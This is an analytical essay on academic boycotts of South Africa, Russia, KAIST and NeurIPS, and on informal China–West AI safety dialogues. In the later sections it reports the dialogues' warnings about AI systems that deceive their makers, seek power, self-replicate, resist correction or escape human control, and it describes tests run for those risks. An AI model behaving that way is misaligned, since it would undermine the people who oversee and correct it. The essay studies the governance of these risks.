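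Conference attendance fell quickly too. Science|Business's *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) counted about 35,000 conference papers with a Russia-based author in 2021 and 20,000 in 2022. Sanctions made travel and conference fees harder to pay for, and many Russians could not get visas. But the Russian government had also launched a university funding programme in 2021 that counted only journal articles, which gave universities less reason to send people to conferences.

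It is not clear which fields suffered most. Orlova argues that China and military spending partly made up for the lost Western ties in science and technology, while the social sciences and humanities were badly damaged. By 2023–2024, leading universities had closed or suspended more than 90% of their joint degrees with universities in Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations. Yang Ding found that scholars who stayed in Russia published much less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, and more on food security and economic development. Orlova's evidence for science and technology is mainly a list of new agreements, which universities may sign without doing much research, so the publication data are a better guide to what scientists did.

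Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022, and by 2026 it had more than 15 agreements with Chinese institutions. Its laboratories work with Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology on AI and quantum technology. MIPT has signed more than 35 agreements since 2022, many in the same fields. A boycott meant to stop Western knowledge from reaching the Russian military may therefore have led Russian institutions to share their knowledge with China, which the United States regards as the stronger rival in AI.

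### Nuclear risk and the Arctic

Some of the lost scientific contact affects other countries' safety as well as Russia's. *Science Diplomacy and Scientific Sanctions against Russia* (Krasnyak and Ruffini, 2025) lists the Arctic and nuclear non-proliferation among the areas where Russia has used scientific exchange as diplomacy.

The United States suspended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Pugwash has kept its Russian members, and private contact has remained possible but become more dangerous and harder to arrange. The sanctioned institutions include the Kurchatov Institute, where Velikhov worked, and MIPT, which for years housed Russia's best-known independent centre for arms control research. According to Orlova, the Treasury's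 measure makes any cooperation with MIPT illegal for American citizens.

The Russian government has also put up barriers. It has declared at least 18 Western universities and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford, which did much to preserve the history of the warhead exchange. Russians can go to prison for working for such an organisation or giving it money. A June 2025 law also requires the FSB's approval before foreigners take part in listed kinds of research. American scientists therefore could not, on their own, restore the kind of exchange that NRDC arranged in 1986.

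In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences could exempt arms control talks from its own suspension. After 2022 treasuries, funders, universities and laboratories each made their own decisions, so no single body could protect talks on nuclear risk.

In the Arctic, the boycott has mainly meant a loss of measurements. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and a large part of the world's permafrost, frozen ground that releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws. In March 2022 the other seven members of the Arctic Council, the main forum for Arctic states, paused their work with Russia, though the council's expert groups later resumed some meetings online. Western foundations also ended nearly all the joint geographical expeditions they had funded in Russia. Satellites can track the temperature and shape of the land, but scientists need instruments on the ground to measure how much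 gas the soil gives off. Without the Russian stations, estimates of Arctic warming rely more on data from Alaska, Canada and Scandinavia, where conditions differ. Chinese scientists have continued their permafrost research with Russia, so the measurements still exist, but Western climate scientists may not see them.

### Why South Africa was the easier target

South Africa was small, and its scholars depended on journals, books and colleagues in English-speaking countries. No major scientific power offered it an alternative, and even the Soviet Union refused visas to South African scholars. South Africa still evaded most of the boycott through intermediaries.

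The West had more to withhold from Russia than from South Africa. In 2021, Western and Northern Europe and North America supplied almost half of the collaborations of scholars who stayed in Russia. But Russia is much larger, can pay for more of its own research, and had a willing partner in neighboring China. Collaboration with China was already growing before the invasion, and the boycott sped up a shift that the Russian government wanted anyway. A boycott gives less leverage over a government that sees isolation as a way to control its scientists.

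The boycott of South Africa had a clearer demand. The boycotters wanted an end to apartheid, and the ANC could tell foreigners when to relax the pressure. The measures against Russia had several purposes, including punishing the invasion, keeping technology from the military and showing support for Ukraine. The CERN council's delay implied that an end to the war might change its decision, but most institutions have not said exactly what would restore contact. This boycott also shares a weakness with the German one, because no Russian physicist can end the war. Boycotters could have asked universities for something within their power, such as withdrawing support for the invasion, but rectors would still have been afraid to comply. Orlova counts criminal or administrative cases against 29 of them.

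### Academic freedom and complicity

Opponents of both boycotts argued that scholarship should stay open whatever governments do. Critics of the South African boycott said that ideas are not commodities, and that withholding medical research could harm the black patients the boycott was meant to help. The AAUP long opposed academic boycotts but supported divestment from South Africa, distinguishing between withdrawing money and refusing to deal with scholars. *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024), by a group of physicists and other scholars, calls the exclusion of individual scientists contrary to the traditions of science and asks CERN to keep working with Russians through international organisations such as the Dubna institute. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argues in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) that sanctions bring many harms and little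 benefit. He also says that most Russian and Belarusian scientists strongly oppose the war, which may be true but is hard to confirm by survey because they cannot safely say so.

Supporters reply that universities are part of the state. In South Africa they pointed to universities that seemed to serve the ruling party. Olga Polotska, head of Ukraine's National Research Foundation, told Science|Business that even individual collaboration is unacceptable, because Russian researchers belong to institutions that are "part of the system". *Science vs Propaganda* (2024) argues more narrowly that Russian scientists use international journals to legitimise the annexation of Ukrainian territory, and calls for stronger sanctions. Editors could address this harm by correcting affiliations and maps, without refusing every Russian author.

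Complicity is easier to show for some institutions than others. The rectors' letter is weak evidence about a university's staff, because the state largely controls who becomes a rector. The case is stronger for the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. It runs four courses that, according to Orlova, train specialists the country needs to get around sanctions, and the European Union has sanctioned its rector. By Rodin and Yudkin's standard, a foreign scholar would have good grounds to refuse to teach on such a course, but not to refuse to write a paper with a Russian astronomer.

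Orlova, who has no sympathy for the Russian government, recommends something close to this. She would sanction people and institutions that contribute directly to the war, keep ties with the rest, and help scientists who want to leave. Those ties now carry risks for Russian scientists that their Western colleagues may not notice. At least 40 scientists are in detention in Russia, and prosecutors have charged 14 of them with high treason.

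## Boycotts in AI research: KAIST in 2018 and NeurIPS in 2026

In April 2018, a group of AI researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a leading science and technology university in South Korea. Their demand was much narrower than those made of South Africa or Russia, and the university's president could meet it with a written statement. The dispute ended within a week. In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott of NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, after its organisers appeared to bar researchers from several large Chinese companies. The organisers corrected the rule in four days, but part of the Chinese response continued.

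### The demand on KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre on AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, part of a South Korean conglomerate whose weapons included cluster munitions. South Korea is not among the more than 100 countries that have banned these munitions by treaty. Press reports described the centre as part of a global race to build autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

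On 4 April Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, published an open letter signed by more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries. They said they had asked KAIST for assurances and received none. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

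KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He promised to do no research on weapons without meaningful human control, repeating the signatories' own phrase. Walsh welcomed the reply, and the signatories called off the boycott as United Nations talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva.

The signatories made one demand of one person who could grant it, and said in advance what would end the boycott. But they threatened all of KAIST over one centre, so most of the people at risk had nothing to do with weapons. That would have been hard to defend if the boycott had lasted years. It ended before anyone lost much, which fits Biersteker and van Bergeijk's finding on the power of threats.

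### What the assurance changed

There is little sign that anything changed inside the centre. KAIST had first listed its subjects as command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and tracking and recognising objects. Shin now described the work as logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. The two lists overlap, and the promise did not clearly rule out anything on the first. Software that tracks objects, for example, can guide a weapon or help a person watch a border.

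KAIST kept the centre, and neither the university nor Walsh named any cancelled project. The signatories had not asked for inspections, so they had no way to verify KAIST's promise. Shin said KAIST had never planned to build such weapons. If he was right, the boycott secured a promise without changing KAIST's plans.

The promise still had some value because staff and students could hold the president to it, and because the head of a major university in a country with a large arms industry had publicly endorsed a safety norm that governments were still debating. But a statement alone is weak evidence of norm transfer. South Korea is also a US ally, not a rival, so the case shows little about how a hostile government would respond.

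### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

The NeurIPS dispute had a close precedent. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many journals, then told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, because it was concerned that an unpublished manuscript might count as controlled technology.

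A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, suspended its dealings with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, an AFP report in The Star, attributes this to strong opposition from Chinese academics. The IEEE said it acted because the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to publishing. The protest probably made the IEEE more eager for clarification from the department, but the IEEE could lift the restriction only because the answer was favourable.

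The IEEE had faced a similar dispute before. In 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under American embargo. IEEE journals could therefore keep reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. In both disputes, the law turned out to be less strict than the publisher had feared.

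### The wrong list

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in San Diego, so it must follow American sanctions law even though the December 2026 conference is in Sydney. On 23 March it published a handbook for authors and reviewers that, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), explicitly tied submissions to sanctions for the first time. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and it linked to a Treasury search tool to show which institutions it meant.

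The tool covers several lists with different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN). The Treasury freezes the American assets of anyone on it, and Americans generally may not do business with them. Another list names Chinese companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industry, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Americans may not invest in these companies, but the list does not stop them from reviewing the companies' papers. By linking to the whole tool, the organisers had in effect treated the investment ban as a ban on publishing.

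The Wire China, a news magazine that covers the Chinese economy, reports that the ban also appeared to cover those companies' collaborators, so a university professor could have had a paper excluded because one co-author worked at Huawei. The handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions", so researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University in Beijing, both under American export controls, could reasonably have wondered whether they were barred too.

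On 27 March the organisers replaced the link and said that the rule applied only to the SDN list. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised for the alarm, and said the corrected policy matched its practice in earlier years. By 13 April the eligibility section of the NeurIPS (2026) online handbook was a single line referring readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines".

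The narrower list includes the Russian universities MIPT and Skoltech, so the correction did not help their researchers. The Wire China describes the list as one for drug traffickers and terrorist groups, which is incomplete.

### The Chinese response

On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Caixin reported that the call would apply unless the rule changed. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. Two senior researchers at Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, turned down senior roles in the review process.

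Some researchers outside China also refused to review. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined for the first time since 2020. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee any papers that year. She had no ties to a listed institution or a sanctioned country, but objected to the American government deciding who could publish.

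The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, acted on 27 March, the day of the correction. In a commentary, it accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to travel to NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for projects it funds.

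The second measure had an exception. CAST would still recognise the influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it, so a researcher could publish at NeurIPS and then ask the society to evaluate the work. The measure also applied only to CAST's own projects and did not bind universities in hiring or promotion.

Researchers still faced pressure. A Chinese scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair, overseeing reviewers, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Unlike Tan, who could decide for herself in Singapore, these researchers did not feel they had the free choice that the AAUP recommends.

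### Why the organisers gave way

NeurIPS would have had great difficulty running without Chinese researchers. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Chinese corresponding authors also accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society for computer scientists, twice their share in 2020.

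The conference also needs researchers to review papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2020 it received just under 9,500. A large loss of reviewers two months before the May deadline would have been hard to replace. Chinese companies also provide money. KrASIA reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor in 2025, and Reuters reports that Huawei had been a sponsor in the past.

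It is harder to say how much the boycott itself achieved. The organisers call the link a mistake, and if it was, a few polite emails might have been enough to get it corrected. CAST probably had little influence on the correction, because it announced its measures the same day. The China Computer Federation's appeal, which came two days earlier, is a likelier cause, along with individual reviewers' refusals and the anger on social media. Most plausibly, the protest made the organisers check their legal position quickly, and they found they had no duty to exclude Huawei.

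The organisers could not have given way if the law had required the broader ban. If Washington put Huawei on the SDN list, the foundation would have to exclude its researchers unless the Treasury granted a licence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have said whether the organisers had ever asked for exemptions for sanctioned institutions. Some researchers have proposed moving the foundation out of the United States. That would free it from some American rules, but its American staff and reviewers would still have to obey them.

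### What happened after the apology

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. They were still in force in April, according to The Wire China, and CAST has given no public sign of withdrawing them since. In April, officials from CAST and other national bodies were also asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers could not always tie their fate to other people's rules. German academies also stayed away after their exclusion ended in 1926, but they had been excluded for seven years, and the NeurIPS rule lasted four days.

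It is not yet clear how many Chinese researchers stayed away. NeurIPS does not seem to have published its 2026 submissions by country, and the conference does not open in Sydney until 6 December. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase on 2025 (NeurIPS, 2026). That suggests interest did not collapse overall, but a rise elsewhere could hide a fall in China.

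The best available comparison is another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating from A to B, and Chinese universities use these ratings in promotions. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, says that Chinese researchers nevertheless submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. Official disapproval may therefore deter fewer people than the interviews in April suggested. However, a lower rating is a milder signal than a call for a boycott, and it does not imply that researchers who submit papers are disloyal.

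Visa refusals did more than the rating to keep Chinese researchers away from Bremen. China had the most registrations, with 669, or 26% of the total, but the site's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said that German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many applicants who were willing to attend.

Chinese researchers also appear to have kept their place at NeurIPS. The organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University, and Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, gives the first invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (网易, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes him as the first serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. The organisers may have chosen him before the dispute, so the invitation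 is not necessarily a gesture of reconciliation, but it does show that a prominent Chinese scientist was willing to appear while CAST's measures still seemed to be in force.

### Effects on safety research

The KAIST boycott was about safety and produced a public promise that nobody could check. In the NeurIPS boycott, which was about access, none of the Chinese societies' demands concerned how anyone should build or test AI. Both sides could still have lost safety work. The original NeurIPS rule would have kept out a Huawei paper on making models more reliable, while admitting riskier work from a laboratory that was not on any list.

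NeurIPS already has a rule closer to what Walsh and his colleagues wanted. Under its handbook, the conference rejects research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, whoever the authors work for. Reviewers may find the primary goal hard to identify, much as outsiders could not tell what KAIST's object tracking was for. But a Huawei engineer can comply with this rule without changing jobs, which is not possible under a rule about employers.

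The dispute may do more lasting damage by making researchers cautious. Washington's restrictions on research with Chinese institutions already make American universities wary. A computer science professor at an American public university, who limits his dealings with Chinese colleagues although his research is public, told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Since March 2026 Chinese researchers have had a similar reason for caution, because a foreign conference might exclude them without warning and their own scientific societies might penalise them for attending.

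Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint Chinese and American work in AI peaked in 2019. If more Chinese researchers now send their best papers to conferences at home, Western safety researchers can still read those that appear in English, but they will have fewer chances to question the Chinese researchers or hear about concerns they have not published.

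## Unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West

Chinese and Western AI experts also meet outside the big conferences, in small, private, invitation-only talks. Some of these talks have continued through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of US president. Participants have signed joint warnings about AI that escapes human control, and China's leaders now give similar warnings, though it is much harder to show that the leaders got the idea from the talks.

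### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The series has had five meetings, each of which ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Some of the participants | What they agreed |
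|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners; Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity, so countries must coordinate research and rules |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer; the head of research at ByteDance | "Red lines" against AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
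| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic; two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI safety is a "global public good"; states should prepare jointly for emergencies, developers should demonstrate safety, and funders should pay for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Yao and Russell; Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' control; governments should require safety testing and agree on red lines that an international body can verify |
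| London, April 2026 | The four conveners | Countries should work together against cyber and biological attacks that use AI |

The London statement has the most specific forecast, with its signers warning that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Russell among the signers, along with the three conveners who hold the Turing Award or a Tsinghua chair.

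The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series and says it takes no money from companies that develop AI. Staff from those companies can still take part, as the executives from Zhipu and ByteDance did in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, helped host the Venice meeting, and Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner for the Shanghai meeting.

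The Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than the Western ones. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister. Other signers run the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central and city governments. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers report no similar meeting with senior American officials, though policymakers joined the second day in Venice. An official from Singapore's technology and media agency signed the Venice statement, so that meeting was closer to track 1.5 than track 2.

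### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running channel covers military AI. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began it in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by recent graduate Yaqi Li, reports 12 rounds and nearly 40 experts. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a private philanthropy, fund the dialogue, and the teams meet in neutral countries.

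Many of the American participants have worked in government, so they have a better idea than most academics of what officials can accept. Ryan Hass handled China policy in the Obama White House, and Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, speaks for the Chinese side at public events. Fu Ying, the centre's founder, links the dialogue to IDAIS.

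The two teams agree that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under human oversight. They have also written a glossary, which they published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. They discussed its first six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024. For each term, they compared the definitions that each government had already published and did not try to agree on one. An officer who reads an official Chinese statement can use the glossary to check what the Chinese government means by a word.

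### Other channels

According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, there have been a dozen unofficial AI talks between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. The figure is probably for series of talks rather than individual meetings, because IDAIS, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and one general US–China forum alone have held at least 12 meetings in that time.

The China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, a general forum, met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026 and covered AI, trade and political trust. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies sent representatives, and the American side included the Asia Society, a New York nonprofit. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences run a dialogue between legal experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) mentions track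 two dialogues that Singer convenes at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation. In March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, connects many of these groups. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once an affiliate of an AI governance centre at Oxford. Concordia writes papers with Carnegie, hosts a safety forum at China's largest AI conference, and publishes an English newsletter on Chinese policy. Concordia is one of the best sources on the subject, although it has a stake in showing that cooperation works.

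### Looking for common ground in documents

Organisers also need to know which topics will be productive. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for such topics in what each country publishes for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, and company white papers. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign readers.

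Researchers read each document in its original language and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them independently graded how well the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They called the overlap "strong" if most of the material showed the same understanding and "weak" if most of it did not. The researchers did not calculate how often the two graders agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the grades depended on who gave them.

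Agreement was strong on telling users how a system works, making it reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting outside groups. It was moderate on several subjects closer to the concerns of safety researchers, including dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). On these subjects, the same terms could be used for different purposes. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for an assessment of how much AI would add to a person's ability to make a weapon.

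Siddiqui and colleagues match topics to the people best placed to discuss them. They recommend that the two governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and adversarial testing for commercial products, and companies would work on labelling AI-generated content. For track two talks, they suggest model registration, thresholds based on the computing power used in training, and using AI to make other AI safer.

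They set aside privacy, liability, risk assessments, disclosure rules, pilot schemes and "input controls" (limits on data or computing power) because the overlap was weak. Leaving out input controls avoids the dispute over American chip export restrictions, but it also excludes one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders might be able to measure.

The American half of the comparison is already out of date, because about 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Using agreement to choose topics is also a problem, as Siddiqui and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that common ground is not necessarily where talks would be most valuable. If both countries already want reliable products, each can write its own standard without meeting the other. Talks matter more where each country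 would act only if it expected the other to do the same.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The clearest joint commitment on AI came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl had reported that unofficial US and Chinese teams had reached almost the same agreement, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

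The order of events and the similar wording are consistent with norm transfer, and the participants had contacts in both governments. But there is no public record of an official taking the idea from the dialogue, and the American government did not need to. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear strategy prepared while Kahl worked there, had already promised to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether China would make the same commitment.

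Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the leaders' statement to the official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass, who took part in the unofficial dialogue, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Washington could have learned from either channel what Beijing would accept. The statement also required little of either leader, because neither government was proposing to let a machine launch its missiles. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue probably helped by showing that the other side could accept the wording, as Pugwash did for Jerome Wiesner with the test ban.

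China-US Focus, an online magazine on US-China relations, points out that parallel statements of this kind are difficult to verify or enforce. The commitment also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A commander could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way, and a false warning could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

### Limits on AI that escapes human control

The red lines from the Beijing meeting are a better test of whether norms transfer, because following them requires restraint that companies might not otherwise have shown. Since March 2024, similar ideas have appeared in Chinese speeches and in the work of Chinese research institutes and standards bodies, often through people who had signed the statements.

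Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua all signed the Beijing and Venice statements and help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a loose network that includes state agencies, so it gave these scientists a recognised place in Chinese policy. In June 2025 Yao warned publicly that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". IDAIS discussed deception at its Shanghai meeting the following month.

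Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest claim to have changed its practice. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, which called on developers to show that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. A companion report evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, which closely match the Beijing list. The laboratory also used "red lines" for risks it considered intolerable and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

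Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, who attended the Shanghai meeting, now chairs the new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from bodies responsible for policing, cybersecurity and industrial policy, so he does not set the agenda alone. In September 2026 TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and China's AI regulator also drew attention to loss of control, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records.

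The evidence from companies is mixed. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later the company joined AI developers' safety pledges at the Seoul summit. The Chinese government did not sign the governments' statement there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports further safety commitments by Chinese companies, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that pledges from Seoul remained unmet in 2025. In September 2026 Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which is more cautious than publishing everything at once. Concordia's tests suggest that behaviour is changing less than policy. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across leading models while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

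China's president, Xi Jinping, also expressed the idea in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, included the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of Chinese statements.

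### Other explanations for the Chinese position

Chinese officials were worried about loss of control before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. Zeng also briefed the Council that month and raised the possibility of human extinction. By then he had signed two Western open letters about extreme risks from AI. The dialogues gave him allies and a larger audience for concerns he already held.

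Chinese experts could also have learned about these risks by reading. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Tencent white paper cited American tests of dangerous capabilities. Western companies were publishing lists of such capabilities, so the categories in the Shanghai framework might have come from those lists. To attribute them to IDAIS, a historian would need drafts or interviews in which the framework's writers said the Beijing statement had changed what they tested.

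The Communist Party has its own reasons for wanting technology under control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese policy on AI *anquan* covers censorship and data protection as well as accidents. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that regulators still focus mainly on whether AI content obeys state rules. Xi promoted a new international AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai at the same conference, so his warning also helped China's bid to lead on global rules.

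Chinese institutions still disagree about how much loss of control matters. In November 2025 an influential think tank under the industry ministry published a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report discusses models that resist correction but gives loss of control only medium-to-low priority. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 mentioned AI's possible use in making chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard, then removed it from a later draft. Chinese agencies would probably agree with one another more if China had simply adopted the dialogues' conclusions.

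After the July 2026 conference, the Asia Society judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, and that proposals against criminal or terrorist use of AI would do better. The regulator's warning in September suggests that this was too pessimistic about loss of control. But the judgement fits the dialogues, whose focus moved from AI escaping control, at the Shanghai meeting, to attackers using AI, at the London one. The organisers may have been responding to the governments' concerns as much as shaping them.

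The dialogues probably had the most influence on Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the same people took part in the meetings and the testing. They probably had less influence on national standards, because Zhou shares control of the working group with state security bodies. Their influence on Xi is a guess. American scientists signed the same statements, yet in 2025 their government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Joint statements seem to have little effect unless officials already want what they propose.

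### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

IDAIS lists 47 signatories for its first three statements, of whom 20 signed at least two and 11 signed all three. Four of the 47 worked for the Safe AI Forum. A government can learn little about what its own sceptics would accept from agreement among people who already worry about catastrophe. According to Yaqi Li, the Americans in these dialogues and the experts who brief Congress on competition with China largely move in separate circles.

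In a 2023 guide for organisers, Heide, writing with Guest and Aird, advised inviting people who would engage constructively, so that the group could work on shared technical problems without negotiating over everything else. They expected repeated meetings to build stronger relationships, but acknowledged that higher turnover would let more people meet. Choosing guests this way is reasonable for producing a text, but someone else then has to persuade the sceptics. IDAIS did some of this in China by taking its statements to officials and company executives. Brookings reduces the problem by recruiting former security officials, whose colleagues are more likely to believe them.

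The agreed texts are also vague. The Beijing statement forbids AI systems to increase their power "unduly", but contains no test for what counts as undue. Zhipu's chief executive could sign it without knowing which of his models, if any, it would rule out. A shared statement can still give each side the reassurance that Guest and colleagues hope for, which may justify a first statement but not a fifth that is equally general. The organisers have made some progress, as the signers in Shanghai asked for red lines that inspectors could verify. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary avoids the problem by showing where the two governments mean different things by the same term.

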